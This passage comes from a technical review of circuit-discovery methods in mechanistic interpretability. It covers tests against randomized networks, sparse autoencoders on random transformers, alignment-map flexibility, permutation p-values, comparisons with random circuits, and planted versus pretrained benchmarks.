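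This is a reasonable standard, but a circuit still has to meet it. Someone who wants to switch off an overdetermined behaviour has to find and disable every route. Control can also fail when the wording changes. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, researchers found a circuit on one prompt and used it to encourage plural verbs, but the same intervention encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

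Uniqueness matters more when a circuit serves as a record of how a system works. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to the late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs produced statements that attributed the behaviour to different parts of the model.

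## Running the method on networks with randomized weights

The tests so far used networks that contain a circuit for the task. Researchers also need to know what a method returns when there is no circuit to find. They can check this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, repeating the whole procedure, and seeing whether the result is still convincing. If it is, the original result is poor evidence about what the network learned.

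This test comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of image classifiers and found that some maps still looked plausible. A map that looks much the same without the learned weights can't explain what the classifier learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the brain-scan study, uses the term "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis of a system known to lack the mechanism still returns an explanation.

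### What each kind of randomization keeps

There are several ways to randomize a network, and they answer different questions:

| Control | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The network at its original initialization | The architecture and the scale of the weights before training | Did training matter at all? |
| New random weights with matched statistics | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Does the result depend on how the weights are arranged, or only on their scale? |
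| The same, with trained embeddings | The trained vector for each token as well | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| Shuffled weights | The trained values, in a different order | Does the result depend on how the weights are arranged? |
| One block reset | Every other trained layer | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Rotated activations | The distances and angles between activation vectors | Does the result depend on particular neurons or directions? |
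| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything the network had learned by that point | When in training does the result appear? |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the first three in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. On several measures, the networks with matched statistics resembled the trained network more closely than the network at initialization did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the size of the weights. A method could therefore distinguish a trained network from one at initialization just because the trained network's activations are larger, so the control that uses the network at initialization is easier to pass.

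Rotating a set of vectors is a narrower control. It preserves the information a linear classifier can use, so the classifier's accuracy should hardly change. But a claim that one particular neuron represents a concept should fail, because the concept no longer lines up with that neuron.

Partly trained checkpoints may contain an early version of the mechanism, so they aren't really negative controls. They are more useful for checking whether a circuit appears at about the time the network learns the task.

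### Circuit discovery on a scrambled network

Few studies have run circuit discovery methods on randomized networks. The clearest example is an experiment by Conmy and colleagues, who used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The task was induction. If "A B" occurs in a text and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B".

A *reset network* is a trained network whose query, key and value weights have been shuffled in each layer. The shuffling disrupts what the network does but keeps properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer. One experiment ran ACDC, subnetwork probing (SP) and head importance scoring, which ranks components using gradients, on both the trained and the reset network.

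In both cases, the target was the trained network's output. The methods should therefore have failed on the reset network, which no longer had the behaviour that the subgraph was supposed to reproduce. Conmy and colleagues argue that a method that succeeds on the reset network will probably also report false components in ordinary use.

All three methods got much closer to the target on the trained network. But with zero ablation, SP and head importance scoring also reduced the KL divergence on the reset network. SP with resampling did too, to a lesser extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that SP and head importance scoring are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

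The result for SP fits *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), which reports that networks with random weights contain subnetworks with "compelling accuracy". Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a kind of training, even if the weights never change. SP makes this choice by gradient descent, so it may build a subnetwork that does the task instead of finding one that the network uses.

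The results with zero ablation may have a less worrying explanation. The reset changed only the attention heads, so it left intact the trained path from the embeddings directly to the logits. This path can predict likely next tokens from the current token alone. Zeroing the scrambled heads stops them from interfering with this path, which could bring the output closer to the trained network's even without an induction circuit. But this doesn't explain why ACDC, which can also remove harmful edges, didn't benefit in the same way. Measuring the reset network's divergence with all its heads zeroed would show how much of the improvement comes from this path.

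The experiment covers one small model and one task, and it doesn't include EAP or EAP-IG, which came later.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites Méloux and colleagues as evidence that circuit discovery can find explanations in random networks. In a single appendix sentence, without counts, Méloux and colleagues report that untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had more than one valid explanation. They listed every possible explanation rather than running a method such as ACDC. A network that computes a gate must have some mechanism for doing so, whether or not training produced it. The finding therefore shows that circuits can be non-unique without training, but it doesn't show a method finding a circuit where none exists.

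### When there is no behaviour to preserve

Circuit discovery methods normally search a network for a circuit that reproduces the network's output. A network with randomized weights doesn't perform the task, so it is unclear what a circuit found in it should preserve.

The usual faithfulness scores stop working on networks with randomized weights. The rescaled score for a circuit with logit difference $m$ is $(m - b')/(b - b')$, which divides by the gap between the full model's clean score $b$ and its corrupted score $b'$. This gap is about 3.56 for IOI in GPT-2 small. If $b$ were 0.02 and $b'$ were 0.01 in a random network, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.04 would score 300%, and one with a difference of 0 would score −100%. In GPT-2 small, the same change of 0.04 would move the score by about one percentage point.

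KL divergence has the opposite problem. A newly initialized network typically gives similar probabilities to all tokens, whatever the prompt. Corrupting its input barely changes its output, so even an empty circuit can have a divergence close to zero and look almost perfectly faithful.

A random network with larger weights may respond strongly to its input. It might consistently score "Mary" higher than "John" in some sentences. A discovery method could then correctly identify the heads responsible, even though their computation has nothing to do with finding the indirect object.

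Some methods also cannot return an empty result. If a researcher asks EAP for the 100 edges with the highest scores, it returns 100 edges from any network with at least that many. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a test where Anthropic's language model Claude reads a network's weights and names the task it performs. The researchers include untrained networks and always offer "untrained / random weights" as an answer, with the same wording for every network. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it must be relying on prior expectations. For EAP to have a comparable option, researchers would need to set a minimum score in advance and exclude every edge below it.

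### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

There is much more evidence about how sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which some researchers use to define the nodes of a circuit, behave on networks with random weights. An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, called *latents*, only a few of which are active at once. The latents are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. But if equally interpretable latents appear in a random network, a latent's interpretability doesn't show that the trained model learned it.

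Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the three random versions of each. They also included a control that should fail, in which they used a trained model but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise each time the token occurred.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each latent, such as "adjectives describing size", based on text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

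In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of both versions similarly well. The random versions of the smaller models had relatively low scores, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones using the same kind of score. The test therefore seems to separate trained models from random ones less well as models get larger, at least within the Pythia family.

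The latents in the random networks were interpretable because most of them responded to particular words. One latent in an untrained network was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". A language model can describe such latents easily, but the network didn't have to learn anything to produce them. Each token has its own embedding, and random layers don't erase the differences between embeddings.

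Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose that $z$ is a long list of features, most of them zero, and that a matrix $D$ compresses it into an embedding $x = Dz$. If a random layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The same sparse features still describe the output, but in different directions, so an SAE can recover them. In experiments with toy data and word embeddings, the outputs of random MLPs also looked sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect matters more in transformers.

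A different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, take the text that activates it most, and let $p_t$ be the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy of this distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as latents began to respond to more varied words. In random models, the average tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

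Entropy was also consistently high in the noise control, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. The trained network differs more clearly from random ones when entropy and explanation scores are considered together. In random networks, latents that responded to many tokens usually had poor explanations, while some such latents in the trained network had good ones. For example, one latent in the eighth layer responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in text about economic development.

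Heap and colleagues' results show that a good explanation of what activates a latent isn't evidence that the model learned to compute it. For a circuit made of latents, researchers need separate evidence that later components use them. The results don't show that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim this. A latent for a single word can still be part of a real circuit, since a model can't do IOI without keeping track of which names appear.

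### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interchange interventions can also have this problem, even though they test whether changing an internal value changes the output. Researchers often have to learn where a network stores a variable before they can swap its value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if this learning step is flexible enough, almost any algorithm can appear to match a network.

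The step uses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new variables. The experimenter assigns some of these to a variable in the algorithm, replaces their values with those from another input, and uses the inverse to convert the result back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts the map to make the network's output after each swap match the algorithm's. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

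Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with perfect IIA always exists under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some set of activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
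5. The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can determine which inputs a swap combined, and the third means it can choose activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

The theorem's fifth assumption excludes most random networks. Without a swap, an invertible map leaves the activations unchanged, so the network has to give the right answer by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the theorem by citing it as proof that these methods can produce explanations for random networks. Sutter and colleagues' experiments are the evidence for that claim.

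In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm chooses the answer using one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear map, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on randomly initialized models of every size, although these models can't do the task. The two smallest models never learn the task even when fully trained, and their IIA was lower after training than before.

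In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether both pairs or neither contained two equal inputs. The most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80% on random networks. For another algorithm for the same task, whose only internal variable is a copy of the first input, IIA stayed at around 50% even on trained networks. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that theirs was not powerful enough.

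Requiring the map to be linear made the test much more informative. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even at the start. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was near-perfect only in the fully trained model. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

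When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned nonlinear map had a low IIA on the test set, apparently because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check that doesn't require assuming that networks store information linearly, although a wrong map could still pass.

This problem doesn't undermine the IIA scores of the planted circuits in InterpBench, because the experimenters chose the map before training. ACDC and EAP don't learn a map either. SP has more freedom because it trains its masks, which may be why it got further on the reset network.

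### A statistical test

Researchers can turn the comparison with random networks into a hypothesis test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes one that works with any interpretability method and score:

1. Run the method on the trained network and score the result. Call the score $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Make $B$ randomized networks, run the same method on each, and score the results in the same way.
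3. Count how many of the randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one.

If $T_b$ is the score for randomized network $b$, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a researcher makes 20 random networks and none scores as high as the trained one. Then $p$ = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. If one does, $p$ = 2/21, or about 0.095. The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained network as one of the 21. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the trained one would come first by chance one time in 21.

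The number of random networks limits how small the *p*-value can be. With 100, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and divides the 0.05 cutoff by 12 needs a *p*-value of about 0.0042 or less, which requires at least 239 random networks.

A test that randomizes all the weights limits the rate of false positives but doesn't eliminate them, so the paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain is too strong. With a cutoff of 0.05, up to 5% of random networks would still pass if a researcher treated each of them as the trained network.

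The researchers tried the test on *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property of the input from a network's activations. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using each layer of BERT, and did the same with 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because even random layers preserve a word's identity, which often reveals its part of speech.

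A third experiment shows why keeping the trained embeddings can be useful. The researchers used Pythia-160M's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation ($R^2$ ≈ 0.45). Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned to represent location beyond what was already in its embeddings. If the researchers had compared the trained model only with random guessing, they would have attributed all of its performance to the layers, including the part that the embeddings could explain.

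### Choosing a score for circuits

The test is harder to apply to circuits because its result can depend almost entirely on the choice of score. Suppose the score is minus the KL divergence between a circuit and the network it came from. A good circuit in a trained model might have a divergence of 0.5, while circuits in 20 newly initialized networks have divergences of around 0.001 because their components barely affect the output. All 20 then score higher than the trained network's circuit, and $p$ = 21/21 = 1, even if that circuit is exactly right.

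Scoring circuits by their accuracy on the task instead favors the trained network. Random networks choose the right name in IOI about half the time, so almost any circuit that keeps some of the trained network's ability will beat them. Conmy and colleagues compare every circuit with the trained network's output, which gives the trained network a similar advantage because its full graph matches that output by definition.

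Resetting a single layer may be a better control for circuits, because the rest of the network stays trained. If a proposed circuit depends on heads in one layer, resetting that layer should remove those heads from the circuit the method finds or stop the circuit from working. Resetting a layer that the circuit doesn't use should have less effect. But every layer after the reset one receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so an experimenter would have to separate the loss of the circuit from general damage to the network.

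The test can also take a lot of compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that making random networks requires no retraining and that some controls take only a single forward pass. The test takes little compute for methods like EAP, which needs only three passes for each network, or 63 for 21 networks. But ACDC has to test up to 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so running it on 21 networks could take about 680,000 forward passes for each batch of prompts.

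### Objections to testing against random networks

The paper also responds to several objections to its statistical approach, including that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The researchers reply that many improvements so far have been statistical, such as limiting a probe's complexity or comparing it with a random baseline. For circuits, both sides have a point, because Conmy and colleagues' control revealed a weakness in SP, but avoiding that weakness took a different search method.

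Others hold that a network really implements one particular algorithm, and that the aim is to find it. The researchers don't dispute this, but they argue that the evidence still has to single out that algorithm, and they don't think choosing the simplest explanation will always do so. These replies are convincing, but they concern non-uniqueness, which a comparison with random weights can't detect.

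Another objection is that explanations should be treated as descriptive statistics, not as causal claims. The researchers accept this for probes and similar methods. But a circuit is a claim about what would happen if someone changed part of the network, so it needs causal evidence.

The last objection is that if an explanation helps people do something useful, it may not matter whether it passes a statistical test. The researchers answer that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. If someone uses a circuit to change a model's behaviour, for example, the result is hard to judge without knowing how much an arbitrary change would have achieved. The researchers exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, not confirm them.

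### What passing the test can establish

A comparison with random weights assumes that the random network lacks the mechanism. This is usually reasonable for a specific task like IOI, but random layers can do more than preserve their input. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhong and Andreas, which found that transformers could learn algorithmic tasks when training changed only their embeddings and left all the other weights random. Such a network has a real mechanism that runs through random heads and MLPs, so a discovery method that found it would be right.

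Random networks with trained embeddings can still be useful controls. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings to work with those particular random layers, while Heap and colleagues combined embeddings from one network with new random layers. Embeddings that haven't adapted to the layers are much less likely to produce a working algorithm. But Zhong and Andreas's result means researchers should check whether a randomized network can do the task before counting a circuit in it as a false positive.

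A correct circuit can also fail the test if random networks easily achieve the same score. Failure therefore shows that the score can't support the claim, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong.

Passing this test shows that the result depends on training, but an incorrect circuit can depend on training too. Chen and colleagues' three-edge path in GPT-2 small chose the right name 86.7% of the time, probably because ablation changed what one of its attention heads does. The path probably isn't how the model normally finds the name, but it would almost certainly pass a test based on accuracy, because a random network would be unlikely to do much better than 50%. To detect this kind of error, researchers have to keep the trained weights and change the circuit instead.

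## Comparing a found circuit with random circuits in the same model

Another negative control keeps the trained weights and randomizes the circuit. Researchers draw many random subgraphs the same size as the circuit they found, score all the circuits the same way, and see where the found circuit ranks. They can calculate a *p*-value as they would for randomized networks, using random circuits instead.

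*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a six-head circuit with 200 random sets of six heads from the same model. The model has 16 attention heads and classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. With only the circuit's heads, it reached an AUROC of 0.953. The random sets averaged 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit, so *p* = 9/201, or about 0.045. Some random sets scored below 0.65, but several scored above 0.93, so the circuit isn't the only set of six heads that classifies jets well.

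### What to match

Random circuits need to be the same size as the found one because large subgraphs tend to be faithful just by leaving little out. Matching the size isn't enough, since many edges in a random set have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, one to the MLP after it and one to the logits. A random set of 1,000 edges omits both about 94% of the time, and then any edges into that head that the set includes can't affect the output.

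In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by building random circuits from complete paths. They take random walks from the input to the output and combine the paths until the circuit has enough edges. This guarantees that the circuit is connected, but it doesn't match the found circuit's distribution of edges across layers. For example, if each step were chosen uniformly from the available edges, the walks would visit late layers more often than early ones.

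Some layers affect the output much more than others, so a circuit with the wrong heads in an important layer could still beat random heads from the whole model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) therefore compares a circuit with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer but include none of the circuit's own heads. In one test, a small language model had to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads in the first layer lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others in that layer left it at 84.7%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered it to 12.9%, so the first set accounted for nearly all of the layer's effect on the task.

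### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues tested for three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model (preservation), the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit (localization), and the circuit should have no unnecessary edges (minimality).

**Equivalence** tests preservation. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's task score minus the full model's score on a prompt, the hypothesis is

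$$\left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1.$$

The circuit fails if the data show that it beats the model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.

The **independence** test checks localization. The researchers ablate the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores still vary with the full model's scores across prompts. They measure this dependence with a statistic that can detect nonlinear relationships, then shuffle the scores many times to see how large the statistic would be by chance. The circuit fails if the dependence is significant.

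**Minimality** compares each edge with edges that are presumably irrelevant. The effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ is

$$\delta(e, C) = \text{average of } \left|\, s(C) - s(C \text{ without } e) \,\right|,$$

where $s$ is the task score and the average is over prompts. To get a reference, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that its effect is larger than at least 90% of the reference effects, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

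They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sequence reversal | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Found by Conmy and colleagues | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Human-found | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Human-found | Fail | Fail | Fail |
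| Greater-Than | Human-found, later simplified | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which is a useful positive control, but the passes are not all informative. A compiled circuit gives the same output as its model, so it never outperforms the model and would fail the equivalence formula. Shi and colleagues recognise that the formula can't be applied here and count these circuits as equivalent by design. But a circuit in a trained model that tied with the full model on most prompts would also fail, so the equivalence test can reject very good circuits.

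Passing the independence test only means that the researchers found no significant dependence, which is more likely when they have little data. The sequence-reversal model had just six test inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

The induction circuit did best among the circuits from trained models, but this is weak evidence that algorithms find better circuits than people. The circuit comes from a two-layer model, and the researchers tested it with zero ablation, which Conmy and colleagues had also used to find it. A search like ACDC, which removes edges that have little effect, should also tend to produce circuits that pass a minimality test.

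The result for the documentation circuit is unclear. It passes in the main results, but according to an appendix, it is not minimal because fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the reference edges.

The failures on IOI and Greater-Than affect earlier comparisons of discovery methods, which used these circuits as answer keys. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit less faithful. A method that correctly left out those edges would have scored lower on recall in those comparisons.

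### How random circuits compare

The strict tests require a circuit to be nearly perfect, so Shi and colleagues also used a more lenient test that compares the found circuit with random ones. They drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the found circuit was more faithful than over 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% level, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

The next test used larger random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

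Outperforming a random circuit that contains 90% of the model's edges is less impressive than it sounds, because the random circuit can easily lack an edge the task needs. If a task needed 50 particular edges and a random circuit kept each with probability 0.9, the probability of keeping all 50 would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Shi and colleagues make a similar point. If a found circuit is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as the random circuit contains the found one. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the documentation circuit.

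On all four tasks, removing the found circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. This was no longer true for the documentation task when the random circuits could include edges of the found circuit.

Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit by resampling did more damage than corrupting every edge in the model. This is possible because corrupting every edge gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while corrupting only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which can push the output further from the original. The effect didn't appear with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

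### When every circuit passes

Later studies often use random circuits as a routine check, which discovered circuits usually pass easily. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compared circuits in four models with random sets of edges, at the smallest size at which the discovered circuit reached 85% faithfulness. The discovered circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher, so the random ones must have scored close to zero. Khadka replaced each of seven circuits in GPT-2 small with a random subgraph of the same size, and every replacement scored 0.00.

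When every found circuit beats every random one, the test can't show which of the found circuits are better. With 100 random draws, for example, they would all get the lowest possible *p*-value, 1/101.

Sparse circuits in large graphs can be expected to pass this easily. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 157 lead to the logits, and a random set of 1,000 edges would include about five of them. The chance that the set contains a particular three-edge path is about $(1{,}000/32{,}491)^3$, or 3 in 100,000. The jet classifier's control was more informative because each random set contained six of only 16 heads, so it shared an average of 2.25 heads with the found circuit.

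The comparison also depends on which edges researchers draw the random circuits from. Khadka's agent searched only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG had scored highest. Drawing random circuits from those edges would test what the agent adds, while drawing them from the full graph would mostly test EAP-IG's selection.

Matched baselines can be a harder test when researchers use a circuit to change a model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library from Seth and colleagues, uses them in its case studies and reports that guidance from a circuit doesn't always beat them.

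### When the control is unstable

A random control can also give very different results from one draw to the next. Xu found this when testing heads for induction in three models with about a billion active parameters each. For each model, Xu first removed random heads chosen with one random seed, then repeated the experiment with eight more. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Full model | First seed | Mean of eight other seeds | Range of those eight |
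|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 0.65–28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.85–15.60 |

With the first seed, removing random heads from Pythia 1B made it about nine times as accurate. Xu separately removed several of the heads likely to be responsible but couldn't find a consistent explanation.

Removing the 11 heads that Xu had identified in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy to 0%, below the accuracy after removing any of the nine random sets. But the difference between removing the circuit and removing a random set ranged from 0.65 to 36 percentage points, depending on the seed. Reporting only the first seed would greatly exaggerate how specific the circuit is.

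Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough otherwise. Both numbers seem too low. If one random circuit comes close to the full model's accuracy, others still may not, and even five random circuits can't give a *p*-value below 1/6.

A control matched by layer can also include part of the mechanism. In OLMoE, removing a four-head circuit lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0%, but removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it, to 1.30%. Xu attributes the second drop to other heads in those layers with similar roles. The four-head circuit may therefore be incomplete.

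Xu reports identical control results for a second set of circuits, which attend to the previous token. These circuits have eight or nine heads, mostly in earlier layers, so one control can't have matched both sets.

### Random baselines for overlap

Researchers also need a baseline when they claim that two models share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs. They compared circuits in an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights forced to zero. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined.

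They ranked attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and compared the two models' top ten. On proofs that both models solved, the average Jaccard index was 0.666, compared with 0.199 for random sets (*p* < 0.001). The models therefore seemed to share many heads.

Most of this agreement came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose between them by their position in the list, which was the same for both models. Suppose the same 50 heads tie for first place in each model. Taking the first ten on the list gives identical sets and a Jaccard index of 1. Choosing ten at random independently for each model gives an average of two shared heads, for an index of about 0.11. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the average index fell from 0.666 to 0.028.

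The random baseline didn't reveal the problem because it left out the tie-breaking rule. A good baseline has to include every step that could create agreement by itself. The same problem could affect EAP circuits if many edges have equal scores at the cutoff.

When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the conclusion depended on how they drew the random groups. The observed index was 0.163. When they drew every group with equal probability, the random average was 0.126 (*p* = 0.040). When they favored groups with higher scores, the average was 0.155 (*p* = 0.32).

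The second baseline isn't necessarily better. It uses each model's own scores, so if the same groups score high in both models, the random sets will overlap too. It tests whether the top-ten sets agree more than expected from the scores, and a negative result doesn't show that the models have nothing in common.

High overlap can also be uninformative when there are few candidates to choose from. Two searches of the same sparse model had an overlap index of about 0.8, but random draws from the candidates reached 0.75 to 0.77.

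### What a pass means, and harder comparisons

A circuit that beats random circuits contains edges that matter more to the task than arbitrary ones. It may still be incomplete, include unnecessary edges, or work differently when the rest of the model is intact. For example, the three-edge path that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would almost certainly beat random circuits.

The comparison also favours the found circuit because a search selected it for its score, while the random circuits were drawn without regard to score. Scoring all the circuits on new prompts shows whether the found circuit's advantage is limited to the original prompts, but circuits made of arbitrary edges are still a weak baseline.

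Circuits for other tasks are a stricter baseline than random circuits. Sheng and Fu tested whether circuits for simple proof rules could handle proofs that combine those rules. In the ordinary model, keeping the circuits for the right rules preserved 92.6% of the correct predictions. Keeping circuits for the wrong rules preserved 77.4%, and keeping random components matched by size, layer and type preserved 29.8%. About three-quarters of the advantage over random components therefore didn't depend on having the right rules. Sheng and Fu suggest that circuits for different rules share components that respond to the format of the problems.

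Slightly edited versions of the found circuit would be an even harder comparison. Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness scores with edited circuits, and researchers could use the same kind of edit to test a circuit they had found. If EAP-IG returned the 1,000 highest-scoring edges, they could replace the 100 lowest-scoring of these with the next 100 in the ranking and compare the two circuits on new prompts. They could also replace edges at random with others from the same layers, starting with a few and gradually replacing more.

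If the edited circuits perform as well as the original, the evidence doesn't support a claim about the particular edges that changed. The original circuit could still be right, because a model with backup components may have several good circuits. Researchers could first run the test on planted circuits to learn how many wrong edges reliably lower the score.

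## Moving from planted models to pretrained language models

Most of the direct evidence about which discovery methods find the right circuit comes from planted circuits in small networks. Researchers want to use the methods on pretrained language models, which differ from those networks in several ways:

| Difference | Planted models | Pretrained language models | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
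| Size | 1,520 edges in the largest graph that Tan and colleagues tested | 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small | The same false-positive rate returns many more false edges |
| Tasks | Usually one | Many, with shared components | A method may return components that every task needs |
| Shared directions | Few variables compete for space | Many features overlap | An edge carries signals that have nothing to do with the task |
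| Redundancy | Training removes most backup routes | Backup heads and other alternatives | Cutting one important edge may change little |
| Training objective | Follow a chosen algorithm and silence spare components | Predict the next token | Irrelevant edges have small effects instead of none |

These differences are unlikely to affect every method equally, so they could change how the methods rank. For example, redundancy should hurt a method that cuts edges one at a time more than one that learns which edges to keep all at once.

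Even with better planting, an experimenter who imposes an algorithm on a network can't be sure that the algorithm, or the training that imposed it, resembles anything in a language model. If the network is instead trained in the ordinary way, the experimenter doesn't know for certain which algorithm it has learned. A higher score on a planted benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a higher score on a test that measures the skill itself, such as a mathematics test.

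### When failure on a planted model counts

Gupta and colleagues defend the simplicity of InterpBench by arguing that a method that fails even on these small models will probably fail on large ones too. Thurnherr and Scheurer make a similar argument for compiled models.

The argument works only if the planted model is easier in every way that matters to the method. Planted models are usually easier in that they are smaller, perform fewer tasks and have less redundancy. But planting can also create difficulties that a language model doesn't have, such as the very small gradients that may have hurt plain EAP on InterpBench. Greedy searches also depend on the order in which they visit the edges, but that problem isn't specific to planted models.

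Researchers therefore need to know why a method failed before they count the failure against it. They can remove the suspected quirk while keeping the circuit, for example by using another kind of ablation, an earlier checkpoint or a model planted by a different procedure. If the method still fails, the worst-case argument is much stronger.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested many of the same methods on both planted and pretrained models. Their pretrained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the circuit part of the benchmark has four tasks:

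- IOI.
- Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, which the prompt states.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions in an easy and a harder version.

They included the last two tasks because researchers had hardly studied them, so it was less likely that anyone had tuned a method to them. Not every model can do every task, so the main results cover 11 model-task pairs. GPT-2 small appears only for IOI.

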